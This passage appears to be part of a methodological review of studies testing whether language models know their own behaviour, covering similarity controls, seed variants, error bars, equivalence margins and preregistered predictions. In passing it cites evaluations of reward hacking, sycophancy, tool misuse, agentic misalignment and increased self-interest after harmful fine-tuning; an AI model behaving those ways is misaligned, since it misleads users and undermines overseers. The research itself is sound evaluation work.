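They also suggest a test that needs no further training. A researcher could show a model all the items in a condition at once and ask it to predict the overall rate, then ask about each item separately and average the predictions. Both methods give the model the same information, but if it can simulate single answers and can't combine them into a rate, the separate questions should work better. Asking the model to write out its answer to each item before predicting would test whether it can simulate itself but doesn't do so unprompted.

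## Allowing for the similarity between models

In most of the tests described so far, the outsider came from a different model family, as when GPT-4o learned to predict Llama. A self-advantage in these tests could come from similarity alone. A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so its answers could fit its own behaviour best even without privileged access.

The same thing can happen with people. Suppose a researcher asks a woman from Glasgow which of two phrases sounds more natural, then records how she talks. Her answers will probably match her own speech better than a Texan man's, because her upbringing shaped both. Her sister would make a fairer comparison. If the woman's answers match her sister's speech just as well as her own, they show that she knows how people talk where she grew up, but not that she knows anything about her own speech in particular.

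The closest match to a language model is a seed variant, a model of the same design trained on the same data with a different random seed. The seed is a number that determines the random parts of training, such as the order of the data.

Results that show a self-prediction advantage need a control for similarity between models, because similarity can create a false advantage. It is unlikely to create a false tie. In *Would this change your answer?*, two models predicted each other as well as they predicted themselves. Similarity would have favoured self-prediction, so it can't explain that result.

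### Two measures of one preference

Song and colleagues designed their study of grammar and word prediction to control for similarity. They tested 21 open models from four families, without training any of them to predict itself. The models ranged from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

For each pair of sentences, the researchers measured a model's preference in two ways. The direct measure involves no question. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, so they compared the probabilities of the two sentences:

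$$\Delta\text{Direct}=\log P(S_1)-\log P(S_2)$$

If a model gives "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" ten times the probability of the same sentence with "is", ΔDirect is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3.

The other measure comes from asking. The model reads a question about which sentence is better, with the sentences numbered 1 and 2, and the researchers compare the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". They ask again with the sentences swapped, so that a habit of answering "1" cancels out:

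$$\Delta\text{Meta}=\frac12\left[\log\frac{P(1\mid p_1)}{P(2\mid p_1)}+\log\frac{P(2\mid p_2)}{P(1\mid p_2)}\right]$$

Here $p_1$ is the prompt that lists $S_1$ first, and $p_2$ is the prompt that lists it second. If the model picks $S_1$ with 80% probability in the first order and 60% in the second, the two terms are 1.39 and 0.41, and ΔMeta is 0.90.

The word-prediction experiment uses two candidate words for the end of a passage instead of the sentences. In both experiments, the score for a pair of models A and B is the correlation, across items, between A's ΔMeta and B's ΔDirect. When A and B are the same model, the score measures how well that model's answers match its own probabilities.

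### Three possible patterns

To measure how similar two models are, the researchers correlated A's ΔDirect with B's. They then looked at how the score changes with similarity. The invented example below shows how well A's answers might match the probabilities of four models, including A.

| Model B | Similarity to A | Uninformative answers | Informative answers, no self-knowledge | Privileged access |
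|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated model | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Same family | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Seed variant | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| A itself | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.33 | **0.45** |

Uninformative answers match no model, perhaps because A misunderstood the question and answered at random. Without privileged access, informative answers match other models better the more those models resemble A, and they match A itself only as well as that trend predicts. Comparing A with just the unrelated model and the family member would then show an advantage of 0.18 (0.33 against an average of 0.15), all of it due to similarity. With privileged access, the score for A itself is 0.12 above the trend, and this excess is the same-model effect.

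Song and colleagues test for it with a regression, which fits all the pairs of models at once:

$$r(\Delta\text{Meta}_A,\Delta\text{Direct}_B)=\beta_0+\beta_1\,r(\Delta\text{Direct}_A,\Delta\text{Direct}_B)+\gamma_{\text{relationship}}$$

The coefficient $\beta_1$ measures the effect of similarity. The term $\gamma$ depends on how the two models are related. They may be the same model, seed variants, a raw text predictor and the assistant made from it, other members of the same family, or unrelated. The regression sets $\gamma$ to zero when A and B are the same model, so a same-model effect would appear as negative values for the other relationships.

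### No same-model effect

On the 294 grammar pairs on which the models disagreed, unrelated pairs of models scored 0.03 lower than models paired with themselves. No other relationship differed significantly from self, even before the researchers controlled for similarity. After they added similarity to the regression, seed variants scored within 0.02 of self on all six sets of items, and none of the differences was significant.

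With similarity held constant, same-family pairs and unrelated pairs scored 0.04 to 0.09 higher than self. This is weak evidence that models know unrelated models better than themselves, because the regression has to extend a straight line beyond the unrelated pairs. A model's similarity to itself is exactly 1, and no unrelated pair comes that close. If the real relationship flattens out among very similar models, the line will overshoot. Seed variants are a safer comparison because they require almost no extension of the line.

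Only the OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, had seed variants. The study included three variants and one final model at each size, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Song and colleagues analysed these eight models separately.

| Items | Average score, two different OLMo models | Difference when A and B are the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, pairs that divide the models | 0.145 | −0.011 |
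| Grammar, all pairs | 0.362 | +0.001 |
| Wikipedia text | 0.354 | +0.007 |
| News text | 0.395 | +0.003 |
| Grammatical nonsense | 0.155 | +0.006 |
| Random words | 0.180 | +0.008 |

None of these differences was significant, and the same regression on models with at least 70 billion parameters also showed no same-model effect. On the grammar pairs on which the models differed, other models in the same family and unrelated models scored about 0.02 lower than the model itself. Privileged access predicts a difference in this direction, but one this small could easily be chance.

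### Objections to the grammar study

Only three of the eight grammar prompts asked what "you" would produce, and the rest asked about English. A model can correctly label a sentence ungrammatical without drawing on its own probabilities. Song and colleagues averaged the scores over prompts, which would dilute a same-model effect limited to the three "you" prompts. Analysing those three separately would be a simple check.

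The models with seed variants were also unlikely to have self-knowledge, because they were fairly small and had not been trained as assistants. Larger models gave answers that better matched both their own probabilities and those of other models.

On the grammar pairs where the models disagreed, each model's answers correlated at best weakly with its own probabilities, never above 0.25. The correlations were higher on ordinary text and on the full set of grammar pairs, but the models mostly agree on those.

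A more serious problem is that controlling for similarity can hide real self-knowledge. If A's answers come entirely from its own probabilities, plus random error, its score on another model shrinks in proportion to their similarity, as in identity transfer. If A scores 0.15 on itself, its score on a seed variant with a similarity of 0.95 would be lower by less than 0.01, a gap too small for this study to detect. Across all the models, scores would rise linearly with similarity, and A's score on itself would fall on the same line. The regression would then show no same-model effect, even though A had been describing itself.

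The tie between seed variants is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, but other results still count against purely self-specific answers. If A's answers matched other models only because those models resembled A, a model with zero similarity to A should score zero. On the grammar pairs that divided the models, the fitted line instead gives unrelated models a score of about 0.08 at zero similarity. That is more than half of what models scored on themselves, so much of the information in the answers was general.

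The ideal comparison model would share the target's abilities and way of representing things but behave differently on the test items. Versions of the target trained with different random seeds share its abilities and representations, but they may also behave too similarly on those items.

### Lindsey's interpretation

Song and colleagues suggest that Binder and colleagues found an advantage partly because they didn't control for similarity between models. But Binder and colleagues also trained their models to predict themselves, which Song and colleagues did not. One way to separate these explanations would be to train one OLMo variant on its own behaviour and a second variant on records of the first one's behaviour. The closest existing test is Kadavath and colleagues' comparison of two similar models, which found only a very small advantage.

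Lindsey's reading in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* is consistent with both results. On this reading, models model themselves better than they model others because each has privileged access to its own learned abstractions (the internal patterns it developed in training to represent the world), but this does not show that they are explicitly aware of their own processing.

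On this reading, Llama predicts Llama better than GPT-4o can because GPT-4o represents the same text differently. A seed variant with nearly the same abstractions should do nearly as well as the target, which fits the ties among the OLMo models. So Lindsey largely agrees with Song and colleagues about the facts but disagrees about what to call privileged access. The choice of definition matters to a developer, who gains nothing by asking the model itself if a closely related model's answers are as good.

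Lindsey reserves the term "introspective awareness" for reports that meet four conditions:

- The report is accurate.
- It depends causally on the state it describes.
- That influence runs inside the model, not through text the model has already written.
- The model represents the fact that it is in that state, instead of just putting the state into words.

A model could meet the first three criteria without the fourth if it predicts its next word by working out what that word would be. Lindsey also cites a case study of how a model distinguishes names it knows from names it doesn't. The mechanism for recognising a name seemed to operate separately from those that retrieve facts about the person. Such a model could correctly report that it knows who someone is without examining its retrieval.

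Lindsey's interpretation predicts ties between closely related models, so such a tie can't refute it. Ties between unrelated models, like those in the August 2026 study, are harder to reconcile with it, although the outside model in that study could read the target's full response.

### Close relatives in newer studies

Li and colleagues have come closest to plotting accuracy against similarity for newer models. They compared how well several related models described patterns inside a target model, Llama 3.1 8B. One measure of similarity was how closely each model's internal activity rose and fell with the target's on the same words.

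| Model writing the descriptions | Similarity to the target | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 1 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.94 | 77.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.89 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.54 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 70.3 |

The top three scores differ by less than sampling error, so this comparison shows no same-model effect. With Gemma 2 9B as the target, its Instruct version scored 57.1 and the target itself scored 43.5. Li and colleagues present their results as evidence of privileged access, but these scores support the narrower claim that a model and its close relatives do better than an unrelated model. Their test with hints in exam questions included no close relative, so similarity could explain some of Qwen's 25-point advantage.

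The similarity of zero for Qwen is easy to misread, because two models could score zero and still behave much alike. The measure compares the models' internal numbers position by position, and unrelated models arrange the same information differently.

The positive results in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* and from Naphade and colleagues lack a control for similarity. Ashuach and colleagues also had no closely related models in their main comparison, which used three models from different developers. The target's advantage on factual questions was near zero in the early layers and appeared roughly a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network. They think this advantage comes from the target retrieving facts that it happened to learn. A seed variant trained on the same text might have learned most of the same facts and predicted the target just as well.

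### A second run of the same model

For questions about a model's current state, researchers can compare the model with itself in a fresh conversation, which is an even closer match than a seed variant. The temperature experiment by Song and colleagues, described earlier, included this comparison. The two runs share all their training, so similarity can't give the original run an advantage.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) applies this idea to experiments that alter a model's internal activity. An unaltered copy reads what the altered model wrote, and anything the copy can infer from the text counts as observation, not introspection. The full design also includes a stronger model and a trained classifier as observers, but the reported tests use only the unaltered copy.

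A fresh copy of the model is not a useful baseline for questions about general tendencies. For example, it gives in to pushback as often as the original does, and it shares any self-knowledge the original gained in training. The two would therefore tie even if both had extensive self-knowledge.

### Testing commercial models

Developers of commercial models rarely release seed variants or let outsiders read the probabilities of whole sentences. No published study seems to have run Song and colleagues' full comparison on such models. Sampled behaviour can stand in for the probabilities:

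1. Include close relatives of the target, such as the previous release, a smaller version or the same model with a different reasoning setting.
2. Run every model on the same conditions, and correlate each one's measured rates with the target's.
3. Score the target's answers about itself against every model's behaviour, as in identity transfer.
4. Plot those scores against similarity, and check whether the target's own score lies above the trend.

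Because a single model supplies all the answers, differences in skill between models can't affect the plot. Those differences can matter if the researcher instead asks each model to predict the target. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 72B learned to predict the correctness of Llama 3 70B's exam answers better than Llama itself did, and attributes this to Qwen knowing more of the right answers. A more capable model's skill can therefore hide an advantage that the target gets from similarity or self-knowledge.

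Sampling error affects where the target model belongs on the horizontal axis. Song and colleagues read each model's probabilities directly, so they could set its similarity to itself at exactly 1. When rates are estimated from samples, two rounds from the same model might correlate at only 0.81. The correlations with other models contain the same kind of error, so the target belongs at 0.81. Placing it at 1 would make the trend predict too high a score, which could hide a real same-model effect.

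Blandfort and Pawar have released measurements that would allow a first attempt. They ran three frontier models with reasoning on and with reasoning off, and left each model's other setting out of its comparison pool, although that setting is the most similar comparison available. A researcher could check whether the answers a model gives with reasoning off fit its behaviour in that setting better than its behaviour with reasoning on. Three such pairs would provide only limited evidence, and on some evaluations a model may behave too similarly in the two settings to tell them apart.

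Some developers let customers fine-tune their models, so researchers can create twins that behave differently. Plunkett and colleagues' method would work well here because they used it on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. A researcher could fine-tune two copies of one model to weigh the features of a choice differently, ask each copy what weights it uses, and score both reports against both copies' choices. The copies start out identical, so general similarity would not favour either one. Even if each copy's report fitted its own choices better than the other's, Plunkett and colleagues' caveat about stored facts would still apply.

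## Deciding how large a gap counts as evidence

When a model predicts itself better than a baseline does, no fixed number of points makes the gap convincing. Llama 70B beat the cross-trained GPT-4o by 17 points in Binder and colleagues' test, but Song and colleagues suspect that similarity between models explains part of that lead. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a model's own explanations helped by only about one percentage point more than another model's, but the study was large enough that chance is an unlikely cause. The strength of the evidence depends on the gap's size relative to its uncertainty and to the largest gap the behaviour allowed, and on the rival explanations the comparison leaves open.

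### A gap on 500 items

In a hypothetical test, a model and an outside observer each predict the model's behaviour on the same 500 items. Both are right on 200 items and both are wrong on 150. Only the model is right on 90, and only the observer is right on 60. The model scores 58% and the observer scores 52%, a self-advantage of 6 percentage points.

To find the uncertainty, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working with the difference on each item. Here the difference $d_i$ is +1 where only the model is right, −1 where only the observer is right, and 0 elsewhere. The standard error of the average difference is

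$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

With these numbers, the standard error of the gap is 2.4 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, so it runs from about 1 to 11 points. Only the 150 items that exactly one predictor got right are evidence about which is better. If the two were equally good, each of those items would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 90 to 60 would happen about 2% of the time.

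An analyst who saw only the two totals, 58% and 52%, would have to treat them as scores from unrelated sets of items. The interval for the difference would then run from −0.2 to 12.2 points and include zero. Pairing the scores item by item narrows the interval because the model and the observer tend to get the same items right.

The calculation also assumes that the items are independent, which is wrong if many of them are versions of one question. Miller recalculated the standard errors of three public tests to allow for related questions, and they grew by factors of 1.1, 1.9 and 3.1. The factor of 1.9 comes from a test that includes each mathematics question in several languages. If the invented items were as closely related as those, the interval would run from about −3 to 15. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) asks each question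 in six wordings and handles the problem by resampling questions rather than wordings.

### One pair of models

The interval from 1 to 11 points covers only uncertainty about the items. With 50,000 items it would shrink to about half a point either side, but the result would still apply to only one model and one observer. A different observer might interpret the evidence better, and a different model might have no advantage.

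*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* shows how much the choice of model pair can matter. The researchers trained models to predict how often an edit to a prompt would change an answer. When they paired Qwen3-8B with GPT-OSS-20B, they found an advantage for self-prediction. When they paired Qwen with Llama, Qwen could outperform Llama even at predicting Llama's own behaviour. A team that tested either pair alone would have drawn the wrong general conclusion.

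The task matters too, since the same two models gave conflicting results on exam hints and on more varied edits.

When the predictors are fine-tuned models, scores also vary by chance between training runs, so a single cross-trained model might have scored a few points higher with a different random seed. Kaplan repeated three fine-tunes with new seeds and found that the results agreed within their intervals. A study that relies on cross-training could make the same check.

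### Averaging over models and evaluations

A claim about models in general requires a sample of models. Blandfort and Pawar treat each combination of model and evaluation as one data point. For each of their 93 usable combinations, they subtract the correlation for the generic-subject question from the correlation for the self-report question, then average the differences. They use two methods to judge whether the average difference could be due to chance.

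- A **bootstrap interval** comes from drawing the same number of differences at random from the list, allowing repeats, and taking the average. After 10,000 such draws, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval.
- A **sign-flip test** starts from the idea that, if the two questions were equally good, each difference could as easily have come out with the opposite sign. The analyst tries the possible patterns of signs and counts how often the average lands at least as far from zero as the real one.

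The two methods can disagree in small samples. Suppose five models show self-advantages of 0.12, 0.08, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. Every bootstrap draw has a positive average, so the interval excludes zero. But the sign-flip test has only 32 possible patterns of signs for five differences, and two of them (all positive and all negative) are as extreme as the observed one. Its p-value therefore can't fall below 2/32, or about 0.06, however large the advantages are. Blandfort and Pawar note this limit and rely mainly on the bootstrap for comparisons within a single evaluation. This makes it easier for a gap to count as evidence, and those intervals are probably too narrow.

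The intervals for the full set may also be too narrow. The bootstrap treats the 93 combinations as independent, but the twelve entries come from nine underlying models, three evaluations reuse the same bank of exam questions, and the two airline evaluations score the same conversations. Resampling whole models, similar to Miller's correction, would be more cautious, and the released data should allow it.

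Testing many combinations separately makes false positives more likely. With nine independent evaluations and no real advantage on any, the chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level is 37%. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that corrects for this with Holm's procedure, among others. Under Holm's procedure, the smallest of nine p-values must fall below 0.05/9, or about 0.006, the next smallest below 0.05/8, and so on until one fails. The library applies the correction to every comparison, including those a researcher might prefer not to report.

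### A ladder of claims

An interval that includes zero may mean that the advantage is tiny or that the test was too small to detect it. To distinguish these cases, Blandfort and Pawar fixed a margin of 0.05 in correlation and a scale of five verdicts before scoring the test data. They name the last two verdicts without giving cut-offs, so the table separates them at the margin, which is an assumption.

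| Verdict | 95% interval for the self-advantage | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Entirely between −0.05 and +0.05 | −0.03 to +0.04 |
| Bounded no-advantage | Upper end below +0.05, but lower end beyond −0.05 | −0.12 to +0.02 |
| Unbounded null | Includes zero, with the upper end at +0.05 or above | −0.06 to +0.08 |
| Small advantage | Above zero, but starting below +0.05 | +0.01 to +0.09 |
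| Substantial advantage | Entirely above +0.05 | +0.07 to +0.15 |

The self-advantage over the generic question was −0.03 on the eight evaluations that the written predictions covered, with an interval from −0.10 to +0.04. This result counts as "bounded no-advantage". The comparison between frontier and smaller models counts only as an "unbounded null" because its interval reached +0.17.

Equivalence tests usually use a 90% interval because they test each side separately at the 5% level, and Kaplan follows that convention. Blandfort and Pawar use a stricter 95% interval, so the same data could pass Kaplan's test and fail theirs.

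### Where the margin came from

Blandfort and Pawar set the margin at 0.05, one fifth of the average correlation of 0.25 for item-informed self-prediction on the tuning split. They defend this choice by comparing it with two conventions. Medical trials that test whether a new treatment is no worse than an old one often accept a loss of half the old treatment's effect, which is much more than a fifth. Researchers also usually call a correlation of 0.1 small, and the margin is half that.

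Fixing the number in advance was good practice, but neither argument shows that an advantage of 0.05 is negligible. In a medical trial, the margin is a fraction of the old treatment's benefit over no treatment, but here it is a fifth of the self-predictions' total accuracy. The generic question achieves about the same accuracy without asking about the model, so 0.05 could be a large part of whatever accuracy is specific to the model. The convention about small correlations applies to a single correlation and is little help in judging a difference between two. It would be better to base the margin on a practical decision, such as how much extra accuracy would lead a developer to ask the model about itself.

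A single margin also doesn't account for how much a model could beat the baseline by on each evaluation. On reward hacking, the published averages imply a noise ceiling of about 0.94, and the cross-model behaviour mean scores 0.89. A model with perfect knowledge of itself could therefore beat that mean by only about 0.05, which is the whole margin. On exam accuracy it could gain about 0.02, and on DiscrimEval, where much more of the behaviour is specific to one model, at least 0.40. The possible gains are larger in practice, because models' actual answers about a typical assistant are much less accurate than the cross-model mean. Averaging across evaluations can also hide a real effect. An advantage of 0.20 on two of nine evaluations and none on the rest averages 0.04, which is inside the margin.

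The more serious problem is that the verdict depended on the self-reports scoring slightly worse. The interval extends 0.07 either side of its centre, so it could not fit between −0.05 and +0.05 and could not show equivalence. Had the estimate been exactly zero, the upper end would have been about +0.07 and the verdict "unbounded null". The estimate was negative largely because of PropensityBench, where most models denied everything when asked about "you". The average difference across all nine evaluations is also −0.03, but it is almost exactly zero without PropensityBench. Denying everything lowers the self-report score, but it is hardly evidence that a model lacks self-knowledge.

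The best-matched wordings, in which the scene and the question differed only in their subject, gave similar results. The upper ends of the intervals were +0.08 with a description and +0.06 with the exact items. Both are above 0.05, so both results are unbounded nulls. The study therefore gives good grounds for saying that it found no advantage, but weaker grounds for saying that any advantage is below 0.05.

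### What remains after the pool mean

The partial correlation described earlier tests whether a model's answers add anything to the cross-model behaviour mean, or pool mean for short. Its formula is

$$r_{sb\cdot m}=\frac{r_{sb}-r_{sm}\,r_{bm}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sm}^2)(1-r_{bm}^2)}}$$

Suppose a self-report correlates at 0.40 with measured behaviour and at 0.50 with the pool mean, and behaviour correlates at 0.60 with the pool mean. If the pool mean were the only link between the self-report and the behaviour, the two would correlate at 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30. Dividing the remaining 0.10 by √(0.75 × 0.64) = 0.69 gives a partial correlation of 0.14. Most of the original 0.40 came from information already in the pool mean.

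Blandfort and Pawar found an average residual of +0.12 (+0.05 to +0.20) for predictions made with the exact items in view. This accounts for about 1.4% of the variation that the pool mean leaves unexplained. The residual was positive in 52 of 87 combinations. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time, so the result depends on some fairly large positive values as well as on how many values were positive.

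A positive residual is necessary but not sufficient for showing self-specific knowledge, because recitation can also produce one. For example, suppose the pool mean correlates at 0.90 with a general pattern in how assistants behave, since a handful of models can only approximate that pattern. The tested model's behaviour correlates with the pattern at 0.60, and its recited answers at 0.50. If nothing else connects the answers, the behaviour and the pool mean, the answers correlate at 0.30 with behaviour and at 0.45 with the pool mean, and behaviour correlates at 0.54 with the pool mean. The formula then gives a model with no self-knowledge a residual of 0.08, two thirds of what the study found.

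The measure can also miss privileged access. If a model can detect which exam questions it will get wrong, and every other model gets the same questions wrong, the pool mean predicts those errors too, so the model's accuracy about itself isn't counted as privileged access.

### Ties at the floor and the ceiling

Two predictors that both fail will tie, as the models did when they guessed their own temperature. Sometimes a failing score hides information. In one part of *Would this change your answer?*, models saw a moral dispute in which the user had stated an opinion, and predicted whether removing the opinion would change their verdict. The correct answer was "yes" in half of the cases. The untrained Qwen3-8B answered yes every time, so it was right in 50% of cases. The trained Qwen3.5-397B answered yes in 11% of the cases in which the opinion mattered and in none of the others, so it was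 right in about 56%.

The larger model's estimates separated the two kinds of case better than its yes-or-no answers suggest, although these scores look nearly tied at chance level. AUROC depends only on how a model's estimates rank the cases, so it would not penalise a model for rarely answering yes. Researchers should check such a measure before reporting that neither side could tell the cases apart.

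When accuracy is near the ceiling, the model and the baseline may both succeed because the task is easy. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* describes a model whose answer changes on only 5% of edits. Always predicting "no change" is then 95% accurate, which leaves only 5 points for any advantage. The share of the baseline's errors removed, the measure used earlier for explanations, is informative here. A 3-point gap removes 60% of the errors of a 95% baseline but only 6% of the errors of a 50% baseline.

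### Tuning that favours one side

A researcher who tries eight wordings of the self-report question but only one of the generic question will tend to find an advantage for the self-report even when none exists. If the eight wordings are equally good and chance moves each score by about 0.05, the best of them will score about 0.07 too high on average. That error alone exceeds Blandfort and Pawar's margin and matches the average gain they found from choosing wordings in hindsight. In one case, that gain was 0.28.

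Researchers can also tune the scoring rule. On sycophancy, some models consistently rated themselves strongest in the subjects where they gave in most. Blandfort and Pawar tried a rule that learns from other conditions whether to reverse a model's ratings. When models had to choose between pairs of items, the rule raised the correlation for self-reports on sycophancy from +0.23 to +0.35. A team that applied the rule only to self-reports, and only where it helped, could easily conclude that the models had hidden self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar applied it to every method. The correlation for the generic question on sycophancy also rose, from +0.13 to +0.18, and the average over all evaluations fell for nearly every method, including self-reports.

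### Predictions written in advance

Before scoring the test split, Blandfort and Pawar wrote down thirteen expected outcomes, with thresholds and the wording they would use if each one failed. Nine held, one held partly and three failed.

In the identity transfer failure described earlier, a self-advantage of +0.21 on PropensityBench became −0.11 on fresh data. Without a second split, researchers could have published the +0.21 as a discovery about self-knowledge of tool misuse.

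Another failure involved predicting behaviour by running the model on newly written scenarios. Showing the scenario writer the exact test items improved these predictions by 0.22 on the tuning split but changed them by −0.01 on the test split. The third failure was the comparison between frontier and smaller models. The ranking of evaluations by self-specific share held only partly.

Part of this shrinkage is predictable. The largest of several noisy gaps is usually the one that chance has inflated most, so it tends to fall when researchers measure it again. Kaplan found that even a real effect can shrink this way. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, harmful fine-tuning made one model about 18 points more self-interested. Kaplan chose to study self-interest further partly because this shift was so clear, wrote new questions for it, and found a shift of 12 points.

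Nine of the thirteen predictions held, but that count doesn't measure reliability because some were much easier to satisfy than others. Self-reports had to correlate with behaviour at no more than +0.17, and the correlation was +0.03. For DiscrimEval, the researchers would have accepted either a partial correlation with an interval above zero or positive values in at least seven of twelve entries. The result met both conditions, though coin tosses would meet the second 39% of the time. Predictions from newly written scenarios had to stay below +0.12 and scored +0.105, but adding the agentic misalignment evaluation raises the figure to +0.14. The researchers had excluded that evaluation from the predictions in advance, so the claim counts as having held.

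### How much data a test needs

A planned test should be able to detect the smallest gap that would matter. Under the usual convention, which is an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level, that gap is 2.8 standard errors. For the invented test with 500 items it is 6.8 points, so a real advantage of 6 points would quite often go unnoticed. Miller's formula gives the number of independent items needed to detect a gap of size $\delta$:

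$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\operatorname{Var}(d)}{\delta^2}$$

If the model and the observer still differ on 30% of items, detecting a 3-point gap takes about 2,600 items. Halving the detectable gap always takes about four times as many items.

Sampling each question repeatedly can help detect smaller gaps when the model's answers vary from one run to the next. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Most of the uncertainty that remains comes from which questions the test includes, and only adding new questions reduces it.

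The same arithmetic applies to averages over models. The interval for Blandfort and Pawar's comparison of the two questions implies a standard error of about 0.033, so the study had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of about 0.09. To detect an advantage of 0.05 with the same probability, it would have needed roughly 320 combinations of model and evaluation instead of the 93 it had, if the new ones were as noisy as the existing ones and independent of one another.

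Kaplan adds a check that takes little extra work. Every model in that study answered every question twice, and the analysis compared the two sets of answers as if they came from different models. The true difference is zero, and the 95% intervals for self-interest wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, in line with the expected 5%. A self-report study could likewise use its own analysis to compare two batches of one model's answers to the generic question. If the batches often differ "significantly", the study's intervals are too narrow.

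### A checklist for published claims

1. **What does the gap subtract?** A lead over random guessing is not a lead over the commonest answer, and neither is a lead over an observer with the same evidence.
2. **What does the interval cover?** It should come from paired differences and allow for related questions, repeated models and, where relevant, separate training runs.
3. **How many models does the claim rest on?** One pair supports a claim about that pair on that task. Testing both directions prevents one model's greater skill from passing as self-knowledge.
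4. **How large could the gap have been?** The noise ceiling, the best fixed guess and the cross-model mean set the room available.
5. **If the claim is a tie, what would the test have missed?** The upper end of the interval answers this. "Not significant" does not.
6. **Did both sides get the same treatment?** Count the wordings, examples and scoring rules that the researchers tried for each.
7. **How many comparisons did the researchers run?** A single positive evaluation out of nine needs a correction or a replication.
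8. **Did the result hold on fresh data?** Look for thresholds fixed beforehand, and check whether the prediction could easily have failed.
9. **Whose behaviour do the answers fit?** Score them against other models, including a close relative, and score answers about other named models against the answerer too.
10. **Would the same answers have come from a different question?** If the generic question does as well, the accuracy is no evidence that the model used knowledge of itself.
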